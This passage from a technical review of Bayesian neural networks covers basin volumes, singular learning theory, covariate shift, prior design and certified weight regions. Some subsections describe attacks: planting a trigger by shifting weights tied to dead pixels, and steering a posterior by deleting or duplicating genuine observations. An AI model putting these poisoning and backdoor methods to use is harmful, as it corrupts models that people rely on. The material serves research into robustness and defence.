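Bad networks were also easy to find. On a problem with two interleaved spirals, Huang and colleagues stopped normal training after every tenth pass through the data and switched to the poisoned loss. Each time, they found a nearby network that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on the test data.

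To measure volume, they defined a network's basin as the surrounding weights with a training loss below 0.1. They picked 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance $r$ to the edge of the basin in each. With $N$ weights, the volume is

$$V=\omega_N\,\mathbb{E}[r^N],$$

where $\omega_N$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $N$ dimensions. On SVHN, the basins around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

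A small difference in width can produce such an enormous ratio. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of the ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10, a radius 9 per cent larger in every direction is enough.

Posterior mass depends on density as well as volume, but the difference in likelihood is too small to offset a volume difference this large. SVHN has 73,257 training images, so two networks with mean losses between 0 and 0.1 differ by at most 7,326 nats in log-likelihood, or about 3,200 orders of magnitude in likelihood. If the volume estimates were accurate and the prior densities similar, the poisoned networks' basins would have practically no posterior mass compared with the good networks' basins.

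### Why the volume estimates are too low

However, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) shows that the method typically vastly underestimates the volume. Suppose a basin in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid with 500 axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10. Its volume is $10^{500}$ times that of the unit ball. A random direction has a component along every axis, and the short axes determine how soon it reaches the edge, typically at $r=1.407$. The estimate from that direction is $r^{1000}$, or about $10^{148}$, times the volume of the unit ball, which is some 350 orders of magnitude too small.

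The average depends on rare directions with a huge $r$, and a few thousand samples will almost never include one, so the estimate is usually too low. The chance that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of $k$ is at most $1/k$, so large overestimates are unlikely and the estimate serves as a lower bound. To raise the estimate, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often, using gradient statistics that common training algorithms already store, and correct for the uneven sampling.

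They also redefined the region. Their "local volume" includes the weights reachable in a straight line from the trained network while its predictions change by less than a set Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually 0.01 nats. They weight the region by the Gaussian used to initialize the weights, so the volume is a prior probability and cannot be infinite. They estimated this probability at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ for Pythia 31M, a small language model.

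On CIFAR-10, they found a smaller local volume for a poisoned image classifier with 3.4 million weights than for a normal one. The difference appeared even when they measured predictions only on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume became the smaller of the two only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

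Both volumes in this comparison are lower bounds, so their order could be wrong. Improved sampling raised the estimates without changing their order, which is somewhat reassuring, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close the estimates are to the true values. Measuring along straight lines also misses any part of a region that lies around a bend, and measuring around one network doesn't show how many similar regions there are. These studies used ordinary networks and did not calculate a posterior.

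### When the largest region gives the wrong answer

Networks in large regions of weight space do not always generalise well. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) confirmed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that poisoned networks typically have smaller basins, even when the mislabelled examples amount to only about 3 per cent of the original training set. They then compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data, using the loss on the same small dataset to measure every basin.

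When basins were measured on 60 MNIST images, networks trained on those images alone had larger basins than networks trained on all 60,000, but their test accuracy was only 67.5 per cent, compared with 97.7 per cent for the networks trained on the full set. The better networks also fit the 60 images, but they occupy so little volume that training on 60 images practically never reaches them. As the dataset grows, the basins of the worse networks shrink faster, until the better networks have the largest basins that remain.

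If these volumes reflect posterior mass, then with 60 training images most of the mass is on networks that get about a third of test images wrong. Similarly, the posterior mean in the Gaussian model was often wrong when there were few examples, even without an attacker or bad labels.

The pattern sometimes failed on the spiral problem and on modular arithmetic, where networks trained on plenty of data had smaller basins than networks trained on even more. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins may together hold more volume than a few large ones. Posterior mass depends on their total volume, which none of the three studies measured.

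### Many copies of the same network

Counting regions is difficult because many of them contain the same function. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) expresses the posterior as a mixture that gives every ordering equal probability, so all the weights in a given layer have the same marginal distribution.

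A Gaussian around a single solution covers only one ordering of the hidden units. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, another has 1 and −1, and each weight has a posterior standard deviation of 0.1. Swapping the units moves the weights a Mahalanobis distance of 31.6 and lowers the Gaussian log density by 500 nats, but the network still computes the same function. Leaving out the other orderings therefore doesn't affect predictions, but it does mean that a large Mahalanobis distance doesn't prove that someone has damaged the network.

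The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, described in the first section, causes more problems. The prior penalises large weights, so it gives higher density to some rescaled versions of a network than to others, and exactly one version of each network has the smallest penalty. Laurent and colleagues found that small networks trained with weight decay never reached that version, so the symmetry still affects where trained weights end up.

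Rescaled versions of a network lie along a curve, but a Gaussian spreads along a straight line. Suppose the network is $w_1\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$, both weights have a standard normal prior, and the data constrain the product $w_1w_2$ to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The posterior peaks near $(1,1)$. A Laplace approximation with the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix has a standard deviation of 1 in the direction where one weight rises as the other falls. A draw one standard deviation along that line lands near $(1.70,\,0.29)$, where the product is 0.49, about five of the data's standard deviations below 1. The exact posterior bends towards $(1.70,\,0.59)$, where the product is 1.

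Wrong predictions from weights drawn from such a Gaussian may therefore come from the approximation, which would make the estimate of $q(x)$ too high. The estimate can also be too low if the Gaussian leaves out distant regions of weight space that fit the data and predict a different class. Finding out which effect is larger requires samples from a better approximation.

### Singular learning theory

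Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many weight settings give the same function. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum. For small $c$, as Scherlis and Belrose summarise the theory, this volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises in every direction, as it does around the peak of a Gaussian, then $\lambda=N/2$. Flat directions make it smaller.

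With two weights, for example, if the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi c$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and $w_2$ can take any value between −1 and 1, the region is a strip of area $4\sqrt c$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. At $c=0.0001$, the strip has 127 times the area of the disc.

With $n$ training examples, raising the mean loss by $1/n$ lowers the log-likelihood by one nat, so the posterior mass near a solution with coefficient $\lambda$ scales roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$. If two solutions fit equally well but have coefficients of 100 and 110, then with 60,000 examples the first has about $6\times10^{47}$ times as much mass, ignoring constant factors. A solution that misclassifies the chosen input could have either coefficient, so the theory doesn't imply that flat regions give the right class.

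How far real networks depart from the Gaussian case depends on what one measures. Scherlis and Belrose found that the local volume of Pythia 31M grew as the cutoff to the power $N/2$, as it would for a quadratic loss, whereas studies of the training loss find smaller exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference arises because they measured changes in predictions instead of training loss, or because their Gaussian weighting limits how much flat directions can contribute.

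An exploratory student project, *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Singular Learning Theory*, looks for a link between the coefficient and resistance to altered inputs. It uses small ordinary networks, mostly trained on synthetic 3-by-3-pixel images, and does not perturb their weights. Networks with lower coefficients generally resisted PGD better, but the project found no correlation when it measured the coefficient in the hidden layers alone. One plot omits negative estimates, which are a sign of an unreliable estimator because the true coefficient cannot be negative.

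Touré and Stephens (2026) use "singular" in another sense in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*. They write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and place the approximate posterior on those factors. All of the posterior's mass then lies on a set with zero volume in the full weight space, so comparing ordinary volumes would be meaningless for such a network.

### Average mass and the mass for one input

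The poisoned networks had to fit the training data while being wrong on most of a large set of images, and networks that do both seem to occupy very little volume. Being wrong on one chosen input is a much weaker condition, since the network can be right almost everywhere else. The basin comparisons therefore suggest that networks that are wrong on many inputs have little posterior mass when there is plenty of data, but they do not bound $q(x)$ for a particular $x$.

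Suppose a single posterior draw gets 5 per cent of 1,000 test images wrong on average. If every image has $q(x)=0.05$, a majority vote over many draws makes no mistakes, but if 50 images have $q(x)=1$ and the rest have $q(x)=0$, the vote gets those 50 wrong. The average alone shows only that at most 10 per cent of the images have $q(x)$ of one half or more, since a larger share would push the average above 5 per cent.

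Izmailov and colleagues plotted the probability that each of 100 posterior samples gave to the true class of eight CIFAR-10 test images. The probability was close to 1 in every sample for some images, but for others it was close to 1 in some samples and close to 0 in others, so a sizeable share of the sampled networks were confidently wrong. Eight images are too few to show how common this is, but the observation doesn't depend on any estimate of volume. The Gaussian formula $\Phi(-m_0/s)$ can also give such different results for different inputs under one posterior, because $m_0/s$ depends on the input.

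Sampling is a practical way to find inputs with a large $q(x)$, but it cannot confirm that $q(x)$ is very small. If 720 independent draws all classify an input correctly, the 95 per cent upper limit on $q(x)$ is still 0.4 per cent, and successive samples from a chain are not fully independent. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million draws, or more than a century of computation with three chains running at once and each draw taking an hour.

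## Experiments on how training data misleads the posterior

A posterior can put much of its mass on the wrong class because the training data leave some weights undetermined, because the prior does not favour networks that generalise, or because someone has tampered with the data. Experiments on Bayesian neural networks have shown that undetermined weights do harm. The dispute over whether the usual priors are at fault is mostly theoretical, and the main study of tampering tested only simpler models.

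### A pixel that is always black

The 20-layer network from the previous section, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, beat an ordinary network by more than 5 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 images. But on heavily pixelated images it got only 44 per cent right, compared with 69 per cent for the ordinary network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) set out to explain this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that the inputs change after training while the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same.

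Their simplest case is a "dead" pixel, such as one in the corner of an MNIST image, which is black (zero) in every training image. A unit $j$ in the first hidden layer receives

$$z_j=b_j+\sum_i x_iu_{ij},$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ and $u_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to the unit. If $x_i=0$ in every training image, $u_{ij}$ has no effect on the likelihood. Write $v$ for all the other weights, and suppose the prior treats $u_{ij}$ as independent of them. Then

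$$p(u_{ij},v\mid D)\propto p(D\mid v)\,p(v)\,p(u_{ij}),$$

so the posterior of $u_{ij}$ is exactly its prior. The MAP setting puts this weight at the peak of the prior, which is zero, and an ordinary network trained with weight decay therefore ignores the pixel. Every draw from the posterior gives the weight a random value instead.

This affects the network's output only when the pixel is nonzero. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for the weights of their MNIST networks. If 100 dead pixels take the value 1, each hidden unit receives an extra random number with a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$, and this number differs between units and between draws.

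Averaging over draws removes this noise in linear regression, where the averaged prediction equals the MAP prediction, but not in a network with hidden layers. For example, a ReLU unit whose input would have been 0 outputs 0.40 on average when noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to that input. Izmailov and colleagues also prove that if one dead pixel becomes bright enough, the class that a sampled network predicts depends only on its weights, not on the rest of the image. The proof covers draws in which one class wins by a clear gap. It also assumes that the prior on the other weights is bounded, so it does not apply to Gaussian priors.

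The same argument applies to any direction in input space along which the training data never vary. In the two-weight neuron from the first section, the two features were always equal, so the difference between the weights kept its prior distribution. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the image, so the argument applies to the patches under the filter instead of the whole image.

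Bortolussi and colleagues, whose theorem appears in the fourth section, use the same undetermined directions to argue for robustness. The two results are compatible because the theorem covers only the average slope on the data surface, and the corruptions here move images much further from that surface than typical adversarial changes do.

### What happened to corrupted images

To test the explanation, the team sampled small networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, keeping 90 draws from a single chain. The table gives accuracy for a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST:

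| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

A more direct test added noise only along chosen principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt the Bayesian neural network but hardly affected the MAP network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation. The sampled first-layer weights also followed the prior almost exactly in the low-variation directions. Together these results are strong evidence for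 the proposed mechanism, at least in small networks.

The mean-field network did better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on all six corruptions, even though it approximates the posterior less accurately. A mean-field Gaussian cannot give a combination of several weights its full prior spread while keeping other combinations tightly constrained. Izmailov and colleagues show that a Gaussian with a full covariance, which can do this, would have the same problem as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Deep ensembles mostly avoid the problem because each member is approximately a MAP solution.

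Very small training sets leave more directions undetermined, and with them Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was also less accurate than MAP on ordinary test images. With 50 training images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 53.4 per cent of test images correctly and MAP 66.4 per cent. With 100 the figures were 65.4 and 74.3 per cent, and with 1,000 they were nearly equal at about 90 per cent. Unlike in the Gaussian model of the third section, averaging in a nonlinear network can introduce errors.

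Averaging did help on one misleading dataset, a version of MNIST in which ten added pixels reveal the correct label during training but not at test time. A convolutional network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 64.3 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 48.6 per cent for MAP and 73.0 per cent for an ensemble of ten networks.

### A prior that follows the data

*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) notes that researchers in almost all areas of Bayesian deep learning use a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and usually consider no alternative. Izmailov and colleagues propose a different prior for the first layer, called EmpCov:

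$$u_j\sim N(0,\;aC+\epsilon I),$$

where $u_j$ collects the weights into unit $j$, $C$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $a$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. If the inputs never vary along some direction, $C$ contributes nothing there and the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. The weights then stay close to zero in that direction, as they do in the MAP solution. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

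EmpCov raised a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent under Gaussian noise and from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent under impulse noise, which turns random pixels fully on or off. It barely helped with brightness or fog. Those corruptions add roughly a constant $c$ to every pixel, which shifts a convolutional filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior that pulls this sum towards zero greatly improved accuracy under both corruptions, but did not help with Gaussian noise.

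Neither prior fully solves the problem. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the network with EmpCov still did worse than MAP. On the images with label-revealing pixels, EmpCov lowered the accuracy of the fully connected network from 90.8 to 87.0 per cent. Those pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed large weights on them. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead makes the prior depend on the test input, so that uncertainty grows for inputs far from the training data.

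### Hiding a weight change behind dead pixels

The experiments changed only the inputs, but an attacker who can edit the posterior means could exploit the same undetermined weights. Suppose the attacker raises the means of the 100 weights that connect the dead pixels to one hidden unit by 0.04 each. With posterior standard deviations of 0.1, the shift has a Mahalanobis distance of 4. Predictions stay exactly the same on any image whose dead pixels are black, so tests on such images cannot reveal the change. When all 100 pixels have the value 1, the shift raises the unit's input by 4 in every posterior draw, while random noise in the weights gives that input a standard deviation of about 1.

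The attacker has in effect installed a trigger. The EmpCov prior would make the trigger easier to detect but no harder to install. If the posterior standard deviation of these weights were 0.001, the same shift would be at a distance of 400.

### Does the prior favour networks that generalise?

When two networks fit the training data equally well, only the prior can separate them. Gelada and Buckman built a criticism of Bayesian neural networks on this fact in a blog post. They start with a correctly labelled training set $D$ and enlarge it to a set $C$ by adding inputs with wrong labels. Earlier experiments had shown that networks can fit arbitrary labels, so some network $f_{\text{bad}}$ fits all of $C$. It is right on every training example and wrong on the added ones. Let $f_{\text{good}}$ be a network that is right on both. Each assigns probability 1 to the training labels, so Bayes'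 theorem gives

$$\frac{p(f_{\text{bad}}\mid D)}{p(f_{\text{good}}\mid D)}=\frac{p(f_{\text{bad}})}{p(f_{\text{good}})}.$$

Gelada and Buckman call a prior generalisation-agnostic if it gives such networks similar probability. They argue that under such a prior, no amount of training data determines the label of an input outside the training set. For example, there are 1,024 ways to label ten inputs with two classes. If the prior makes them all equally probable, then after seeing nine of the labels, each class still has probability one half for the tenth input.

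Their case that real priors resemble this one is much weaker, and they call it "pure speculation". They observe that a Gaussian prior assigns similar density to nearby weights, and that training hardly moves the weights from their starting values whether the labels are right or wrong. Good and bad networks should then have similar prior density, but this does not imply that they have similar prior mass.

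Andrew Gordon Wilson had defended Bayesian neural networks on Twitter before the post appeared. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, a note that grew out of a response to "recent misunderstandings", argues that the distinctive feature of the Bayesian approach is averaging over weights, not the prior. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) give the fullest version of the opposing view in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. They agree that networks can fit random labels, and even want a model to allow for them. They distinguish a model's support, the datasets to which it gives any probability, from its inductive biases, the relative probabilities of those datasets. A convolutional network can represent noise, but they argue that its structure gives far more prior probability to functions that suit images.

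They measure this with the marginal likelihood, the $p(D)$ in the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which is the probability that weights drawn from the prior would produce the observed labels. They report that it is much higher for correctly labelled datasets than for noisy ones. They also find that Gaussian processes can fit images with random labels, yet generalise when trained on correct labels, so this behaviour is not unique to neural networks.

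In principle, the marginal likelihood can test Gelada and Buckman's claim directly. Given $D$, the posterior probability of the wrong labels on the added inputs is $p(C)/p(D)$. If $C^*$ is the same enlarged set with the correct labels, then $p(C)/p(C^*)$ is the posterior odds of the wrong labels against the correct ones. A generalisation-agnostic prior would make this ratio close to 1.

The two sides agree that bad networks exist and that the likelihood cannot rule them out. They disagree about whether a simple Gaussian prior over the weights, combined with the architecture, gives those networks much less mass than the good ones.

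On ordinary test images, the evidence favours Wilson and Izmailov. A fully agnostic prior would give a classifier about 10 per cent accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 images, but the networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in the previous section reached nearly 90 per cent. Gelada and Buckman anticipated such results and suggested that Bayesian neural networks may work only because practitioners approximate the posterior badly. If so, a closer approximation should do worse, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior more closely than mean-field variational inference, did better on those images.

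On corrupted images the order reversed, as Gelada and Buckman's suggestion would predict. In directions where the training inputs never vary, the posterior is the same as the prior, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero gives no extra probability to weights that will cope with a change. They therefore seem to be right about those directions and wrong about inputs that resemble the training data.

Wilson and Izmailov's claim that good networks hold the most posterior mass also relies partly on basin volumes reported by Huang and colleagues, which are only lower bounds. Even if the claim is right, it does not mean that any particular input is protected, for the reason given at the end of the previous section.

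### Steering a posterior with genuine observations

An attacker who controls the dataset can choose what the posterior will be. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, allow the attacker only to delete or repeat genuine observations. The attacker knows the data and the model, and the victim does not suspect an attack.

Let $k_i$ be the number of times that observation $i$ appears in the altered dataset, so that 1 means unchanged and 0 means deleted. The victim's posterior becomes

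$$p_k(w\mid D)\propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid x_i,w)^{k_i}.$$

The attacker picks a target distribution $\pi_A(w)$, which is the posterior that the victim should end up with, and solves

$$\min_k\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_A\,\|\,p_k\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i|k_i-1|\le B,\qquad 0\le k_i\le L,$$

where every $k_i$ is a whole number. The budget $B$ limits the total number of deletions and extra copies, and $L$ limits how often any one observation may appear.

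The derivative of the objective with respect to $k_i$ is the average log-likelihood of observation $i$ under the current posterior minus its average under the target. The attacker should therefore copy observations that the target makes more probable than the current posterior does, and delete those that it makes less probable. The attacker can estimate the derivative from samples of the two distributions, without a formula for either. The objective would be convex if fractional copies were allowed. One group of algorithms solves this easier problem and rounds the result to whole numbers of copies, and another changes one observation at a time.

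| Data | Model | Changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated points | Linear regression | 20 | The posterior of the slope, originally around 0.3, largely overlapped a target centred on zero |
| 404 Boston house prices | Linear regression | 30 | The mean coefficient for the number of rooms fell from 3.2 to 0.8 |
| 16,560 Mexican businesses | Linear regression | 20 | The mean effect of microcredit on profit went from −4.71 to 6.28 |
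| 979 text messages | Logistic regression | 10 | The word "send" became evidence against spam, with more than 90 per cent probability |

In the microcredit study, changing 0.12 per cent of the data moved the 95 per cent interval for the effect entirely above zero, to between 0.02 and 12.43. A policymaker who relied on this result would have concluded that the loans raised profits. The attack also changed the estimated noise level substantially. In the housing data, most other coefficients hardly moved. The spam result came from a one-step algorithm modelled on FGSM, which altered other coefficients more than the slower algorithms did.

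The attacker can also target the uncertainty. In the simulated data, 25 changes doubled the standard deviation of the slope. Reducing it was harder, since at least 35 changes cut it by only about a quarter and also moved the mean.

The attacks had little effect on data with little noise, because there were few outliers to delete or copy. An informative prior also reduced their effect. With a prior for the rooms coefficient centred on 3.0 with a variance of 0.01, 30 changes left the posterior mean between 1.4 and 1.6, whereas under the two vaguer priors it fell below 0.8. But that prior was centred close to the estimate from the clean data, and a less accurate one would have given less protection. Carreau and colleagues point out that removing duplicates is a limited defence, because real datasets contain genuine duplicates and the attacker can use deletions alone.

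Carreau and colleagues did not test any neural networks. They say the framework could attack deep Bayesian models, but consider those models less interesting targets because their individual weights have no clear meaning. Computation is another obstacle, because each step needs fresh samples from the altered posterior. The 20 changes to the microcredit data took 160 seconds for a model with three parameters, and sampling a network as large as the CIFAR-10 one in the previous section takes far longer. They suggest that variational inference could make larger models feasible.

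### How altered data move the weights

The effect on the weights is easy to calculate under the Laplace approximation. To first order, changing the counts moves the MAP weights by

$$\delta\approx\Sigma\sum_i(k_i-1)\,\nabla_w\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance. The most damaging direct shift in the second section was also a gradient multiplied by $\Sigma$. Altered data therefore tend to move the weights most where the remaining data constrain them least.

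Suppose the training set of the two-weight neuron also contained three observations at $(2,0)$, two with the correct label 1 and one with the wrong label 0. The MAP weights are then $(0.64,\,1.32)$, and the score at $(2,0)$ is 1.27. An attacker deletes the two correctly labeled observations and duplicates the mislabeled one, which makes three changes to 103 observations. The new MAP weights are $(-0.02,\,1.93)$, and the score at $(2,0)$ falls to −0.05. The classifier still gets 89 of the other 100 labels right.

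The weights have moved a Mahalanobis distance of 1.3, measured with the original posterior, which is almost exactly the minimum that an attacker with direct access to the weights would need. The actual attacker never touched the model file or the memory, and every remaining observation is genuine, including the mislabelled one.

The attack worked because only a few observations determined the prediction at $(2,0)$. If the data lacked them, deleting and copying observations could change only the sum of the two weights, because the two features are equal in every other observation. Turning the score at $(2,0)$ negative would then take 79 changes to the 100 observations, and the classifier would also get $(1,1)$ wrong. So an attacker limited to genuine observations cannot move the weights in the undetermined directions that are easiest to exploit by editing weights, but can move them with few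 changes in directions that only a handful of observations determine.

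## Certified weight regions and training for flatness

A certificate proves that no change within a stated region is damaging. Researchers developed certificates for Bayesian neural networks to handle altered inputs, but one family also covers altered weights because it works by enclosing regions of weight space. Some training methods have a similar goal but provide no proof. They search for weights whose neighbours also fit the training data.

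### Boxes of safe weights

In 2020, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out to bound the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for every input in a region $T$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}=\Pr_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big(f_w(x')\in S\ \text{ for all } x'\in T\big).$$

For a classifier, $S$ contains the scores for which the correct class ranks highest. If $T$ contains only the original input $x$, then $P_{\text{safe}}=1-q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the posterior mass on weights that misclassify $x$. A lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ then gives an upper bound on $q(x)$ with no sampling error.

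The method has four steps:

1. Draw a weight vector from the approximate posterior and put a box around it, so that each weight can vary within its own interval.
2. Calculate bounds on the output that hold for every weight vector in the box and every input in $T$.
3. Keep the box if even the worst output within those bounds is safe.
4. Repeat, then add up the posterior mass of the boxes kept, counting any overlap only once.

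Interval bound propagation carries out the second step one layer at a time. If a weight lies in $[w^L,w^U]$ and the value it multiplies lies in $[z^L,z^U]$, the smallest and largest products are among the four products of the end points. Adding these extremes over all the connections into a unit, together with its bias, gives an interval for the unit's input. An increasing activation function such as ReLU then maps the ends of that interval to the ends of the interval for the unit's output.

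These bounds are always valid but can be loose. Suppose a hidden value $z$ lies between 0 and 2, the correct class has score $z+1$, and another class has score $z$. The margin is always 1, but the intervals for the two scores, $[1,3]$ and $[0,2]$, overlap. Linear bound propagation reduces this problem by bounding each layer with linear functions instead of constants, but it took about five times as long in the 2020 experiments.

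For a Gaussian posterior without correlations, the mass of a box with lower corner $l$ and upper corner $u$ is a product over the $k$ weights:

$$P(\text{box})=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right].$$

### A certificate worked by hand

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network of two weights, whose output is

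$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)\big).$$

The input is fixed at 1, both weights have independent standard normal posteriors, and the output is safe if it is at most 1.

When both weights lie in the box between −1 and 1, the inner ReLU turns $[-1,1]$ into $[0,1]$. Multiplying by $w_2$ gives $[-1,1]$, and the outer ReLU turns this into $[0,1]$, so every weight vector in the box is safe. The box holds $0.683^2$, or 47 per cent, of the posterior mass.

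The box in which both weights lie between 0 and 2 fails, because its corner $(2,2)$ gives an output of 4. The method discards the whole box, although about 60 per cent of its area is safe.

Three better boxes cover much more of the probability mass. Any weight vector with $w_1\le0$ is safe because the inner ReLU outputs zero, and this region holds half the mass. The region with $w_1>0$ and $w_2\le0$ is also safe and holds another quarter. The square in which both weights lie between 0 and 1 adds 12 per cent. Together, the three boxes give a certified lower bound of 0.867 on $P_{\text{safe}}$, whose true value is 0.948.

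### What the certificate says about altered weights

Because the input was fixed, this guarantee covers only changes to the weights. If a stored weight vector lies in a certified box, an attacker must move it out of the box to cause an unsafe output. If the posterior has no correlations between weights, a box that extends $\lambda$ posterior standard deviations on either side of the mean contains every weight vector within a Mahalanobis distance of $\lambda$ from the mean.

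Certified boxes also remain safe when an attacker alters the means or variances of the posterior, since whether a weight vector is safe depends only on the network and the input. The attack changes only how much posterior mass the boxes hold. Shifting the mean in the example from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ reduces the mass of the three boxes from 87 to 70 per cent, which still guarantees that most draws are safe. Shifting it to $(1,1)$ reduces the mass to 41 per cent, which is too little to guarantee this.

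The boxes also strengthen the smoothing guarantee from the second section, which covers shifts of the mean in every direction and depends on the fraction $p$ of draws that are safe. The boxes give a proven lower bound on $p$, whereas sampling can only estimate it. With $p=0.867$, no shift of the mean shorter than 1.11 can make most draws unsafe.

This protection requires boxes with nonzero width. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) also certifies networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but it shrinks each box to a single sampled weight vector. That is enough for a guarantee about altered inputs, because the stored set of samples contains no other weights, but it gives no protection if someone changes a sample.

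### Why the mass vanishes in large networks

The product formula makes certification very hard in high dimensions. A box that extends 3 standard deviations either side of every mean covers 99.7 per cent of each weight's distribution, but with 1,000 weights it contains only 7 per cent of the posterior mass.

The shape of the certified region also matters. In the 10,000-weight example from the second section, almost all posterior draws classify the input correctly. But if all the weights contribute equally to the margin, moving each one by 0.04 posterior standard deviations in its harmful direction reduces the margin to zero. The largest safe box of equal width around the mean extends only that far in each direction and holds about $10^{-15{,}000}$ of the posterior mass. Extending the box without limit in every weight's harmless direction raises this to only about $10^{-2{,}900}$. For the extended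 box to hold half the mass, the margin would have to be about 380 posterior standard deviations instead of 4.

Batten and colleagues improve on fixed boxes by expanding each one until the check fails. A second version uses the gradient of the margin to expand further in directions that appear harmless. They compared the methods with the same number of bound calculations per image. The table gives the average lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for some of their networks:

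| Network | Largest input change | Fixed boxes | Expanding boxes | Gradient-guided boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

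In the CIFAR-10 row, the input is fixed, so the certificate concerns only the weights. Only the last three layers of that network are Bayesian, and the certificate assumes that the five convolutional layers before them stay unchanged. For one image, using the gradient raised the bound from 36.5 to 97.8 per cent. With the higher bound, if the certificate covers every rival class, the smoothing guarantee implies that shifting the Bayesian layers' means by less than 2.0 in Mahalanobis distance cannot change the majority class. This appears to be a usable guarantee against tampering with the means, although Batten and colleagues do not present it as one.

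The certified changes can still be tiny in absolute terms. In the 2020 study, the MNIST networks with one hidden layer have posterior standard deviations of about 0.00001. The smallest has roughly 100,000 weights, so a symmetrical box that holds 99.9 per cent of the posterior mass must extend about 5.7 standard deviations in each direction, or about 0.00006 per weight. If an 8-bit format covered weights from −0.5 to 0.5, flipping the lowest bit would change a weight by 0.004, far outside that box.

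### Errors in the published bounds

The 2020 paper had reported much stronger lower bounds, between 0.970 and 0.9999 for a collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden units, and claimed useful bounds for networks with more than a million weights. Batten and colleagues found an error in its code. The code combined each weight's intervals from all the boxes before multiplying probabilities across weights. It should have multiplied the probabilities within each box and then added the results.

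The faulty calculation can greatly overstate the total probability mass. Suppose ten boxes lie along the diagonal of a two-weight space, and each covers a different tenth of the probability for both weights. Their total mass is $10\times0.1\times0.1=0.1$, but the faulty calculation gives $1\times1=1$. The method is sound, but with the corrected code, the bound was zero for the 2020 study's network with two layers of 1,024 units, which has about 1.9 million weights.

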